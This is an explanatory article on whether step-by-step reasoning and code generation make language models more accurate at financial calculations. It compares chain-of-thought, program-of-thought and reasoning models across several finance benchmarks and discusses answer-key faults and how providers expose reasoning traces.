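# Reasoning language models in financial analysis: does step-by-step reasoning make them more reliable?

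## What is a reasoning model, and what does financial analysis demand of it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Banks, investors and analysts use such models to compute ratios, read company filings, value businesses and advise clients. A wrong figure in this work costs money, and someone usually has to defend the figure to a client, an auditor or a regulator. Writing out the steps may help the model make fewer mistakes and help readers catch those that remain, but neither benefit is guaranteed.

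### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token takes roughly the same computation, whether it is "the" or the first digit of a company's valuation.

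This affects arithmetic. Suppose a company had sales of $80m last year and $92m this year, and an analyst asks for the growth rate. If the model answers directly, without writing intermediate steps, the first token of its reply has to be right. With a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps in ordinary language, it first writes that sales rose by $12m, then that 12 divided by 80 is 0.15, and then that the answer is 15%. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. This hardly matters for a two-step sum but may matter a great deal for a thirty-step valuation. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives much the same explanation, that a model answering in a single pass has no scratch work and no chance to change its approach halfway.

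Ordinary language models also produce a chain of thought if the user adds an instruction such as "think step by step". The output resembles the worked solutions in the training text. A reasoning model has gone through a further stage of training, usually reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. Researchers call this signal a verifiable reward, meaning one that a computer can calculate by checking the answer. The resulting traces tend to be long and to include re-checks and abandoned approaches. In its simplest form, though, the reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through a wrong step gets the same reward as one without mistakes.

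*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025), a test of financial calculation, describes two early reasoning models. OpenAI trained its o1 model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 in several stages with very few worked examples to copy. Current models also have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. OpenAI puts the usual amount of reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per question.

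In 2021 Zhiyu Chen and colleagues released FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports that take several steps of arithmetic to answer. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve more word problems when the prompt contains worked examples, which they named chain-of-thought prompting. Program of thought, in which the model writes code for the calculation and a computer runs it, soon followed. Reasoning models arrived with o1 in late 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. By the spring of 2026, models had improved enough at mathematics for the finance press to notice. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) reported that they could now plausibly help with quantitative investment research.

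### What users see of the steps

A model's trace is the written record of its reasoning steps. As of late 2026, providers differ in how much of it they return through the programming interfaces that firms use to build models into their own software. The big American companies withhold the full trace. OpenAI and Anthropic return only the answer unless the developer asks for a summary of the reasoning, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement. Among Chinese providers, Moonshot AI returns the reasoning text in a separate field beside the answer, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents the same design. Consumer chat apps may show something different.

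| Provider and model | What comes back by default | What a developer can request | Can the developer switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Answer only | Summary | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Answer only | Summary | No |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Answer only | Summary | No, the lowest level is "low" |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Answer, and usually the reasoning text | Nothing further | No |
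| DeepSeek, V4 | Answer and reasoning text | Nothing further | Yes |

Anthropic has reduced access to Claude's reasoning over time. In 2025 it still returned the full text for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but returned a summary for the Claude 4 models. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, developers receive even the summary only if they request it. Anthropic says it withholds the raw text to prevent misuse. A different model writes the summary, and Anthropic charges for every token of the original reasoning even though the customer cannot read it.

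An auditor who reviews a summary of the model's reasoning is reading a second model's paraphrase, which may not show errors such as a wrong digit or a dropped condition. The user can ask for a worked calculation in the answer, but the model writes that calculation for the reader after it has finished reasoning, and the two may not match. The user can also ask for the internal reasoning itself, but Anthropic warns that several of its recent models might refuse.

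Being unable to turn reasoning off is a problem for researchers too. The cleanest way to test whether reasoning helps is to give one model the same questions with and without it. Researchers can still do this with DeepSeek V4 and some of Anthropic's smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. With GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, they can only compare more reasoning with less.

### Five kinds of financial work

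"Financial analysis" covers tasks that place very different demands on a model. Extraction means finding a figure, such as a company's capital expenditure for 2025 in a 200-page annual report. It requires no arithmetic, but the model has to pick the right row, year and unit. Calculation means working out a new figure from given ones, such as return on equity from net income and shareholders' equity. Classification means labelling text, such as whether a sentence in a central bank's statement points towards higher interest rates, lower ones or neither. Forecasting means predicting something that has not happened yet, such as whether a retailer's earnings per share will rise next quarter. Long assignments, which junior analysts spend their weeks on, combine many steps, such as reading three years of filings, building a valuation in a spreadsheet and writing a memo that recommends a price. A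 model that does this works as an agent, over many turns, with tools such as search, file reading and code.

These jobs differ in how people can check the output. Extraction and calculation usually have one correct answer, which a person with the document can confirm. The correct label for a sentence is whatever human experts agreed on, and sometimes they disagreed. A forecast can't be checked until the event happens, and a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong because of bad luck. A long assignment has no answer key, so experts write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and grade the work against it.

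Providers recommend different amounts of reasoning for different tasks. OpenAI suggests no reasoning for classification and fast information retrieval, on models that allow it, and a medium setting for spreadsheet work. Google advises little thinking for classification and fact retrieval. This guidance is as much about speed and cost as about accuracy, and it may not apply to financial filings. Google's example of fact retrieval is finding where DeepMind was founded, which is much easier than finding the right lease liability in the notes to a set of accounts.

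### What "reliable" means

A single accuracy score hides most of what a bank would want to know before it relied on a model. Reliability has at least six parts:

- Accuracy is the share of final answers that match a trusted reference.
- Step correctness is whether each intermediate step is right, judged against a reference solution or by recomputing it.
- Grounding is whether each statement or number has support in the documents that the model received.
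- Faithfulness is whether the written steps reflect what in fact produced the answer.
- Consistency is whether the model gives the same answer when somebody runs the same question again.
- Calibration is the match between the confidence that a model expresses and how often it is right.

A model draws each token from a set of probabilities, so two runs of the same question can differ. Developers have long limited this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less probable token. Some reasoning models don't allow this. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1.0, and DeepSeek accepts the setting in its thinking mode but ignores it. A firm that needs the same answer each time from these models has to get it some other way, for example by running the question several times and comparing the answers.

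### A hedge-fund fee, worked twice

A problem from Tang and colleagues shows how these parts differ. A hedge fund takes in $120m and earns 35% in a year. It charges a management fee of 2% of year-end assets and an incentive fee of 20% of the profit left after deducting the management fee. The fund must earn a minimum return of 5%, called the hurdle rate, before it can collect the incentive fee. What is the investor's net return in dollars?

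The reference solution applies the incentive fee only to profit above the hurdle. The hurdle is 5% of $120m, or $6m. Fund managers call this a hard hurdle. Some funds instead use a soft hurdle, where the fee applies to the whole profit once the return passes 5%. The two calculations, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Step | Hard hurdle | Soft hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at year end (120 × 1.35) | 162.00 | 162.00 |
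| Management fee (2% of 162.00) | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Profit after management fee (162.00 − 3.24 − 120) | 38.76 | 38.76 |
| Profit subject to the incentive fee | 32.76 | 38.76 |
| Incentive fee (20%) | 6.552 | 7.752 |
| Investor's net return | 32.21 | 31.01 |

The arithmetic in both columns is correct. The results differ by $1.2m, which is 20% of the $6m hurdle, only because the columns use different readings of the contract. The question describes the 5% as the "hurdle rate before incentive fee collection starts", which on its own fits either reading, but the answer key accepts only the hard hurdle. A real fund's offering documents would normally show which reading applies, if the model had them and used the right clause.

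Tang and colleagues classify models' failures as misunderstanding the problem, applying the wrong formula, extracting the wrong number or calculating wrongly. An answer of $31.01m could be either of the first two, and a checker who only redid the sums would find no error. Writing the calculation as code does not remove this difficulty. The dataset includes it as a short Python function, which subtracts the hurdle value of $126m from the $158.76m left after the management fee, takes 20% of the difference, and charges nothing if the difference is negative. The function runs without error, but its subtraction assumes a hard hurdle, and a program that assumed a soft hurdle would also run without error.

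Whether a smaller error counts as a failure depends on the margin allowed in marking. Tang and colleagues accept answers within 0.2% of the reference, which here means roughly $32.15m to $32.27m. A model that rounded the management fee to $3m would get $32.40m and fail, although it would pass under the 1% margin of BizBench, an earlier set of business and finance questions. Charging the management fee on the opening $120m instead of the year-end $162m gives $32.88m, which fails under both margins, although the steps look orderly.

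Grounding and faithfulness can also fail here, in ways that may not show in the final number. A model might apply a hurdle of 8%, which appears nowhere in the question, because that figure is common in private equity and frequent in its training text. It would then report $32.93m, with correct arithmetic. Or, since the dataset is public, the model might have seen this problem in training and produce $32.21m from memory, along with a correct derivation. Accuracy and step correctness would both be perfect, but the derivation would misrepresent where the answer came from and would be a poor guide to how the model would handle a fund it has never seen.

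## Does writing out the steps make calculations more accurate?

Writing out the steps usually improves accuracy on calculations that combine several figures. It helps little when the model only has to copy one number from a page. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that test the same model with and without the steps, because two models can differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

### Why steps can help

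One example is receivable days, the average number of days that a company's customers take to pay. An analyst averages the unpaid customer bills (receivables) at the start and end of the year, divides the year's revenue by that average, and divides 365 by the result. If revenue is 7,300 million yuan and receivables rose from 160 million to 240 million, the average is 200 million. Revenue is 36.5 times that, and 365 divided by 36.5 is 10 days.

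A model that answers directly has to find three figures in two statements and do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. With a chain of thought, it can write down 200, then 36.5, then 10. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, describes the written steps as an external working memory. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training may have taught the model each small operation without showing it how to combine them, and that the steps supply the combination.

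If this is right, writing out the steps should help most when a calculation is too long to do at once. Ni tested Google's Gemini 3 on basic number tasks, such as adding, comparing and converting figures, at its minimal and high thinking levels. With the high setting, accuracy on unusually long numbers rose from 63.4% to 85.0%. On numbers of ordinary length, it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, because extra reasoning can introduce mistakes into calculations the model already does well. The high setting also used 21 times as many tokens.

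Strong models can now calculate many common financial ratios without writing out the steps. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave models the inputs for growth rates, profit margins, earnings per share and similar measures, and told them to reply with only the number. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning effort, got 49 of 50 right. Mistral-7B, a much smaller and older model, got 29 of 100 right, and its wrong answers looked reasonable, such as 23.93% for a gross margin of 42.63%. It is still unclear whether strong models can skip the steps in longer calculations, where they also have to find the inputs.

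### One model, three ways of answering

In January 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues published a test of this kind, the Cognitive Complexity Benchmark, in *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*. They collected 95 annual reports covering five years from 19 Chinese makers of baijiu, a grain liquor. They ran text-recognition software over the reports and gave the models six statements from each one: the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement, for both the whole group and the parent company alone.

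The models had to produce 14 indicators. Operating cash flow needs no arithmetic because it appears in the cash flow statement. Eight others, such as gross margin, use figures from a single statement. The remaining five, including receivable days and return on equity, combine figures from the income statement and the balance sheet.

The main models were Alibaba's Qwen3, in three sizes, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, all from 2025. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Each model answered in three ways: directly, with a chain of thought, and by writing code (program of thought). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three larger models.

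| Model | Mode | Extraction | Within one statement | Across statements | All 14 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Direct | 89.5 | 64.3 | 6.9 | 45.6 |
| | Chain of thought | 92.6 | 74.6 | 29.3 | 59.7 |
| | Program of thought | 90.5 | 79.7 | 42.7 | 67.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Direct | 92.6 | 79.7 | 37.9 | 65.7 |
| | Chain of thought | 92.6 | 80.4 | 42.1 | 67.6 |
| | Program of thought | 92.6 | 78.0 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
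| Qwen3-32B | Direct | 92.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 35.0 |
| | Chain of thought | 92.6 | 51.1 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| | Program of thought | 68.4 | 60.4 | 26.5 | 48.9 |

Zhao and colleagues print 92.6% for Qwen3-235B's direct extraction in one table and 89.5% in two others. Only 89.5% fits their overall average.

The gains are larger on harder tasks. For Qwen3-235B, a chain of thought added 3 points on extraction, 10 on calculations within one statement and 22 on calculations across statements, where code added another 13. For GPT-oss-120B, a chain of thought added only 4 points on calculations across statements, but code added another 18. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, got about 2% of those calculations right in every mode, probably because it could not find the right figures.

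Adding one step to a calculation can make direct answers much less accurate. The current ratio is current assets divided by current liabilities, and the quick ratio subtracts inventory from the assets first. Answering directly, Qwen3-235B got the current ratio right in 88.4% of reports but the quick ratio in only 13.7%. Its accuracy on the quick ratio rose to 49.5% with a chain of thought and 81.1% with code. However, code lowered GPT-oss-120B's accuracy on the quick ratio from 57.9% to 40.0%, for no obvious reason.

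Writing code also made Qwen3-32B less accurate when there was nothing to calculate. It found the operating cash flow in 88 of the 95 reports when it answered directly or with a chain of thought, but in only 65 when it had to write a program. Zhao and colleagues suggest that writing code for a plain lookup gives a smaller model more chances to make mistakes. They recommend having the model answer simple questions directly and write code only for complex ones.

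Writing out the steps has little room to improve the extraction scores for these reports, which probably can't go much higher. Six of the nine scores in the table are exactly 88 out of 95, which suggests that the other seven reports have faults in the recognised text or the answer key.

The result for inventory days, the average time that goods stay in stock, also looks suspect. Qwen3-235B got it right in only 3.2% of reports, even with code. The formula has the same form as receivable days, with the cost of goods sold in place of revenue and inventory in place of receivables, and with code the model got receivable days right in 67.4% of reports. It also got gross margin, which requires the cost of goods sold, right in 89.5%, and the quick ratio, which requires inventory, right in 81.1%. Poor arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain the 3.2% score. The answer key or the marking may be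 at fault, but Zhao and colleagues report neither their prompts nor the margin they allowed for rounding.

All 95 reports also come from one industry in one country. Each company appears up to five times, so a model that misreads one company's statement layout can get several reports wrong. Baijiu makers have unusual inventories because they age their product for years. Analyzing a bank or an insurer would also require different ratios. The percentages in the table may therefore be a poor guide to other companies.

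The three modes rank in the same order with a different model and different companies. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code that is now several generations old, on the FinQA questions about company earnings reports. Codex scored 25.6% when answering directly, 40.4% with a chain of thought and 64.5% with program of thought.

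### Was the direct mode really direct?

A model that has learned to reason may do so even when the user doesn't ask for steps. Users can turn this built-in reasoning off in Qwen3 models, but in GPT-oss-120B they can only set it to low, medium or high. Zhao and colleagues do not report which settings they used. If the built-in reasoning was on, the models also reasoned before giving their "direct" answers, and the comparison understates how much the steps contribute to accuracy.

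Qwen3-235B scored 6.9% across statements, which suggests that its reasoning was turned off, since it would probably have done better if it had worked through the problem. GPT-oss-120B is harder to judge. It scored 37.9% in direct mode, and asking it to write out the steps added only 4 points, as one would expect if it was already reasoning.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), a study of planning puzzles, has a cleaner design. It uses the same system prompt in both conditions, and in the direct condition it turns thinking off through the model's own setting and allows no tools. But such a setting doesn't always control whether a model reasons. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models sometimes skipped the reasoning when the prompt called for it.

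The opposite can also happen, because a model with its thinking turned off can still work through the problem in its reply. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) relies on this, setting GPT-5.2's reasoning effort to "none" so that all the steps appear in the visible text. It may also have happened in Ni's test, where Gemini 3 used no thinking tokens at the minimal setting but its replies averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 at the high setting. The extra text probably included some working. Telling the model to reply with only the number, as Rajpurohit and colleagues did, is therefore a useful part of a direct condition. Researchers also need to check the length of the replies to see whether the model followed the instruction.

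### How program of thought works

Program of thought takes the arithmetic away from the language model. Zhao and colleagues call their version Financial-PoT, and it works as follows:

1. The model reads the statements and extracts the variables it needs. It also puts them into a standard form, so that "10 billion" becomes a plain number.
2. It states the formula in words, without calculating anything.
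3. It turns the variables and the formula into Python code.
4. A computer runs the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.
5. If the program crashes, or the result is missing or inconsistent, the model receives the error and rewrites the code. This can happen up to three times.

For the receivable days worked out above, the code might be:

```python
revenue = 7300
receivables_start = 160
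receivables_end = 240

average_receivables = (receivables_start + receivables_end) / 2
turnover = revenue / average_receivables
receivable_days = 365 / turnover
```

The computer returns 10.0 every time, and it would be just as exact with nine-digit figures. The named variables also let a reviewer compare each figure with the annual report.

Financial-PoT moves the arithmetic from the model to code, but it also makes the model finish reading before it calculates and lets it try again when the code fails. Either of these other changes could raise accuracy on its own. Qwen3-235B's 13-point gain over chain of thought across statements therefore reflects the whole procedure. To isolate the effect of using code, researchers would need to give the chain-of-thought mode the same separate reading stage and the same number of attempts.

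### What code cannot repair

The repair loop catches code that fails to run or returns an obviously bad result. Most wrong inputs and formulas produce an ordinary-looking number. Suppose the same company had receivables of 120 million yuan a year earlier, and its parent company alone had average receivables of 80 million. Each of these mistakes gives a plausible answer:

| What the program uses for receivables | Amount, millions of yuan | Receivable days |
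|---|---|---|
| Average for the year (correct) | 200 | 10 |
| Closing balance only | 240 | 12 |
| Average for the previous year | 140 | 7 |
| The parent company's average, with the group's revenue | 80 | 4 |

The computer can't distinguish these, just as it couldn't distinguish a hard hurdle from a soft one in the hedge-fund problem. An analyst who saw the fall from 10 days to 4 would think the company had become much better at collecting its bills.

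Once a model has a calculator, most of its failures come from using the wrong data. In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents with web search and Python to construct financial indicators from scratch. They examined 300 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and recorded the first error in each. In 87.7% of cases it was a data error, such as a figure from the wrong row or period. In 8.6% it was a formula error, and in some of these the model used a closing balance where the formula required an average. Calculation errors made up less than 3%.

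Yang and colleagues then gave the agents the correct formula and data. Accuracy generally rose above 80% for company and economic indicators, and often approached 100%. It stayed much lower for technical indicators, which traders compute from long series of past prices. A measure of volatility, for example, requires the right window of dates and the right statistical method, so a program can still miscalculate it from correct data.

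The mix of errors depends on how much searching the model has to do. Each FinQA question comes with the relevant text and table. When Khatuya and colleagues reviewed 100 errors from their program-of-thought system on FinQA, only 9% came from retrieving the wrong facts. Another 7% came from problems with the question or the answer key, and the rest were errors of logic. In one case, the task was to find the variation in lease obligations between 2011 and 2012. The program subtracted 148 from 124 and returned −24, but the answer in the key was the size of the change, 24.

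Problems with more steps were still harder even with exact arithmetic. The same system got 80.6% of one-step problems right, 72.6% of two-step problems and 52.4% of those with more than two steps. Each extra step is another chance to choose the wrong figure or operation.

Even errors labelled as miscalculation may have another cause. FinReason Cup 2026, a financial reasoning competition, counts structural, extraction and calculation errors separately. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) reconstructs the counts for the two entries that tied for first place on one of the competition's tasks. At least 23 of their 25 "calculation" errors fell on cases where the calculated value follows directly from the reported one. If a system accepted a wrong reported figure in such a case, the scoring could record a calculation error without any mistake in arithmetic.

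Rajpurohit and colleagues saw an extreme case with their own system, which does all its arithmetic in Python. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, it replied that revenue was $7.10bn, up 7.6% on the previous quarter, and left out the margins. The percentage was calculated correctly, but the figures came from a sample file on AMD, a rival chipmaker. An automatic check passed the answer because every number in it matched a Python result.

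### Can a better outline help?

If most remaining errors come from choosing the wrong figure or method, it might help to tell the model how an expert would approach the problem. Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *FinCoT* on 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, which lead to a professional qualification for investment analysts. For each of nine fields, such as derivatives and financial reporting, they used an AI research tool to collect the standard methods, had people with financial training check them, and turned the result into a flowchart written as text. Each flowchart took about two hours of expert work.

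Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, scored 63.2% with the question alone and 72.6% with a general request to reason step by step. A prompt that set out separate sections for the reasoning and the answer raised this to 78.5%, and adding the outlines raised it to 80.5%. The outlines had a larger effect on length, cutting the average reply from about 3,400 tokens to 380. A shorter reply takes less computing to produce and less time to check.

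The expertise in the outlines seems to explain little of the gain. Nitarach and colleagues also tested outlines singly, using the same one for every question regardless of its field. Scores ranged from 78.9% to 80.7%, and the portfolio-management outline alone did as well as all nine together. Most of the gain may come from following an orderly procedure. The thinking version of Qwen3-8B already did so without the outlines, and it scored 88.2% with the question alone and 87.2% with the outlines.

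*One More Question is Enough* (Wang, Sabanis and colleagues, 2025) uses much shorter guidance. In its method, Expert Question Decomposition, a small helper model adds a simpler supporting question to a financial question before the main model answers. For a question about return on investment, the supporting question might be how much the company invested at the start.

They first trained the helper on about 3,000 financial conversations in which experts had split hard questions into parts. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that compares the main model's answers with and without help. Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward is:

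*r* = *c*(with help) × (1 + 0.5 × |*c*(without help) − *c*(with help)|)

The helper's reward is 2 if its question turns a wrong answer into a right one, 1 if a right answer stays right, -1 if a wrong answer stays wrong, and -2 if a right answer becomes wrong. The formula doesn't reward asking fewer questions, yet the average number of supporting questions fell from 15.0 before training to 6.2 after the first stage and 1.2 after the second.

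Across four sets of financial questions, the added question raised GPT-4o's average score from 62.5% to 65.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.9% to 68.5%. GPT-3.5-turbo gained most, from 47.1% to 57.6%, but its starting score looks too low. Wang and colleagues measured 28.4% for its direct answers on FinQA, while Khatuya and colleagues list 48.6% for the same model and test. This 20-point difference must come from the prompt, the model version or the marking, so part of GPT-3.5-turbo's gain may come from correcting a poor baseline.

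Simply asking for a chain of thought did not help on average in these experiments. On FinQA and a similar test, TAT-QA, three models averaged 48.6% accuracy when they answered directly and 47.5% when asked for a chain of thought. This seems to contradict the baijiu results. One possible reason is that chat models such as GPT-4o often write out some steps anyway, in which case the request changes little. On FinQA, the request raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 58.2% to 53.1%.

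The added question lowered the average score of OpenAI's o3-mini, the one reasoning model in the test, from 67.9% to 59.1%. Wang and colleagues point to OpenAI's advice that such models work best with simple prompts. A firm that uses a reasoning model probably has little to gain from telling it how to reason. The firm can still specify what the filings leave open, such as whether it calculates receivable days from the average balance or the closing one.

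## Do models trained to reason beat ordinary models on finance problems?

Reasoning models usually beat ordinary ones on finance problems with fixed answers. Their lead is large when the model has to know and combine several formulas, and small when it only has to do a little arithmetic on a table. Faulty answer keys or marking hid the lead in some early comparisons.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and ordinary model V3 make a better comparison than most pairs because the company built both from the same base model. They can still differ in more than reasoning, but those differences come mainly from later training.

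### Wrong answer keys hid the gain

Tang and colleagues started FinanceReasoning with 1,330 questions from four older datasets. CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA mostly ask for simple calculations on figures in company reports. FinCode and FinanceMath contain more complex problems, and FinanceMath in particular requires the model to know the right formula.

Annotators checked every question and changed 208 of them. Some answers in the keys were wrong, and some questions were ambiguous. For example, one asked for "the range of" some figures, which could mean 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference, 10.87. The new rules also specified units, signs and decimal places, and set the 0.2% margin for error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after these changes.

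| Question set | Questions changed | V3, original | R1, original | V3, corrected | R1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 113 of 795 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 28 of 288 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 91.7 | 93.8 |
| FinCode | 7 of 47 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 95.7 |
| FinanceMath | 60 of 200 | 58.5 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 83.5 |

On CodeFinQA, R1 went from seven questions behind V3 to 16 ahead, which is still a small lead. On FinanceMath, its lead grew from 12.5 points to 24. R1 gained 25 correct answers there and V3 gained only two, so most of the faults were probably in problems that V3 couldn't solve anyway.

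Corrections to individual questions can't explain the whole rise on CodeFinQA. R1 got 211 more answers right, but the annotators changed only 113 questions. The clearer rules on units, percentages and signs probably explain much of the rest. *FinQAPT* (2024), a study of a question-answering system for financial reports, had already found answer keys that gave a percentage where the question asked for an amount.

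Rankings on the older questions can therefore mislead. On FinQA, the *Fino1 Leaderboard* reports scores of 49.1% for o1 and 60.9% for o3-mini, well below the ordinary models GPT-4o (72.5%) and V3 (73.2%). On XBRL-Math, another of its tests, both reasoning models beat GPT-4o, and o3-mini ties with V3. A reader who saw only the FinQA scores might conclude that training a model to reason makes it worse at finance.

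The scoring method can also fail with reasoning models. *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA* (2026) describes a system that scores the answer options directly instead of reading a written reply. This method doesn't work with Qwen3's thinking mode on, and accuracy on Arabic exam questions fell from 71.7% to nearly the level of guessing. The drop therefore doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

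### Harder problems, larger gaps

Tang and colleagues added 908 new problems, for a total of 2,238, and graded their difficulty from the Python program that solves each one:

*difficulty* = ln(*operators*) + ln(*lines of code* + *pairs of parentheses*)

The receivable-days program shown earlier has four operators, six lines and one pair of parentheses, so it scores about 3.3, close to the average for the 1,000 medium problems. The 238 hard problems average 4.9, and their solutions typically have about ten operators and nine lines of code.

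The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Averaging their published scores by group gives the first two rows of this table, in percent.

| Model | Easy, chain of thought | Hard, chain of thought | Hard, program of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasoning models | 87.4 | 74.5 | 80.9 |
| Seven ordinary models | 86.6 | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 88.0 | 81.1 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
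| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 87.2 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 86.8 | 65.6 | 83.6 |

Reasoning models outscored ordinary models by about 1 point on easy problems and 12 on hard ones. When the models wrote code for the hard problems, the lead shrank to 2 points. The reasoning models' average with code includes QwQ-32B-Preview, a small experimental model that scored only 61.8%. Without it, the lead would be 6 points. R1's lead over V3 also shrank with code, from 16 points to 10.

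A firm can get much of the benefit of a reasoning model by having an ordinary model write code. GPT-4o with code did as well on the hard problems as R1 with a chain of thought, and it used about 230 tokens per problem, compared with R1's 3,100. The best result came from a reasoning model, o1 with code, which solved 13 more of the 238 problems than GPT-4o did.

Harder problems also produced a different mix of mistakes. Tang and colleagues examined 80 of R1's failures when it wrote code to solve the problems. R1 used the wrong formula in one of 20 failures on easy problems and in 14 of 40 on hard ones. Calculation errors made up about 40% of failures at every difficulty level, even though a computer ran the code, because this category includes wrong units, signs and rounding.

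### A second model and a library of formulas

Tang and colleagues also tried splitting the work between two models. R1 worked out how to solve the problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, turned that method into code without using R1's own numbers. This raised accuracy on the hard problems from 83.2% to 87.8% and fixed 92% of the calculation errors. Accuracy was also 2.5 points higher than when R1 wrote the code itself.

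A library of financial functions helped GPT-4o even more. The team extracted 3,133 short Python functions from articles on Investopedia, a financial reference site, and had experts correct them. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote a search query and chose up to three useful functions from the results. Its accuracy with code rose from 83.2% to 91.6%, above o1's 89.1% without the library. R1 gained less, from 83.2% to 87.0%. Giving the models passages from the articles instead of functions lowered both scores slightly.

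However, this test strongly favours the library, which contained the formulas behind many of the questions. GPT-4o wrote the 908 new problems from the library's functions, and about two-thirds of the hard problems are new. An analyst's problems may not match any stored function so closely.

The gain disappeared on a broader set of questions. In *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 10,198 practice questions for the CFA and Financial Risk Manager exams and applied the same retrieval methods. With R1, retrieval corrected 505 wrong answers but made 538 right ones wrong. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, and the relevance check found no useful function for 69% of the questions.

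Lin and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict when a variant of the method would help. The program used retrieval on 8% of the questions held back for testing and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.2%.

### Prompts, agents and languages

If reasoning models already work through a problem, telling them to do so should add little. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Factors Affect LLMs and RLLMs in Financial Question Answering?* They gave five ordinary and four reasoning models 1,945 questions in English, Chinese and French from FAMMA, a set of finance questions that includes both calculations and conceptual problems. The study appeared in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

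The researchers compared asking each question directly with two other prompts, one telling the model to think step by step and one telling it to plan before solving. They also tested two agent frameworks, which organise several calls to the same model. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and revises it once. In S3 Agent, three agents consider the question from different angles. For Chinese and French, they also tested translating the question into English and using cross-lingual prompting, in which the model first relates the question to another language and then solves it.

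The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, compared with asking directly. The middle column leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, because it gained far more than the others from most of the methods.

| Method | Five ordinary models | Ordinary models without Llama | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Plan, then solve | +1.9 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
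| Self-Refine | +0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| S3 Agent | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Translation (Chinese and French) | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Cross-lingual prompting (Chinese and French) | +3.2 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that these methods help ordinary models by making them reason at greater length, which reasoning models already do. The token counts fit this explanation. Asking for a plan more than doubled the average reply length, from 464 tokens to 1,132 for Llama and from 250 to 532 for GPT-4o-mini. Replies from the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, which already averaged about 2,100 tokens, grew by only 6%.

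But apart from cross-lingual prompting, the methods barely helped the stronger ordinary models either. DeepSeek-V3 scored 58.9% when asked directly and no higher with any of the prompts or agent frameworks. Each model answered the questions only once, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. Self-Refine did the most harm to a distilled version of R1 (a smaller model trained on R1's output), lowering its score from 53.4% to 48.0%.

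V3 also beat three of the four reasoning models, probably because it is many times larger. The study's best evidence for reasoning comes from switching the thinking mode of Qwen3 models off and on:

- Qwen3-4B rose from 20.4% to 40.6%.
- Qwen3-8B rose from 27.7% to 45.7%.
- Qwen3-14B rose from 38.1% to 56.8%.

The smallest model with thinking on beat the largest with thinking off. GPT-4o-mini classified the mistakes that thinking fixed in Qwen3-14B. Most were reasoning errors, and about a third came from misreading the question or its assumptions.

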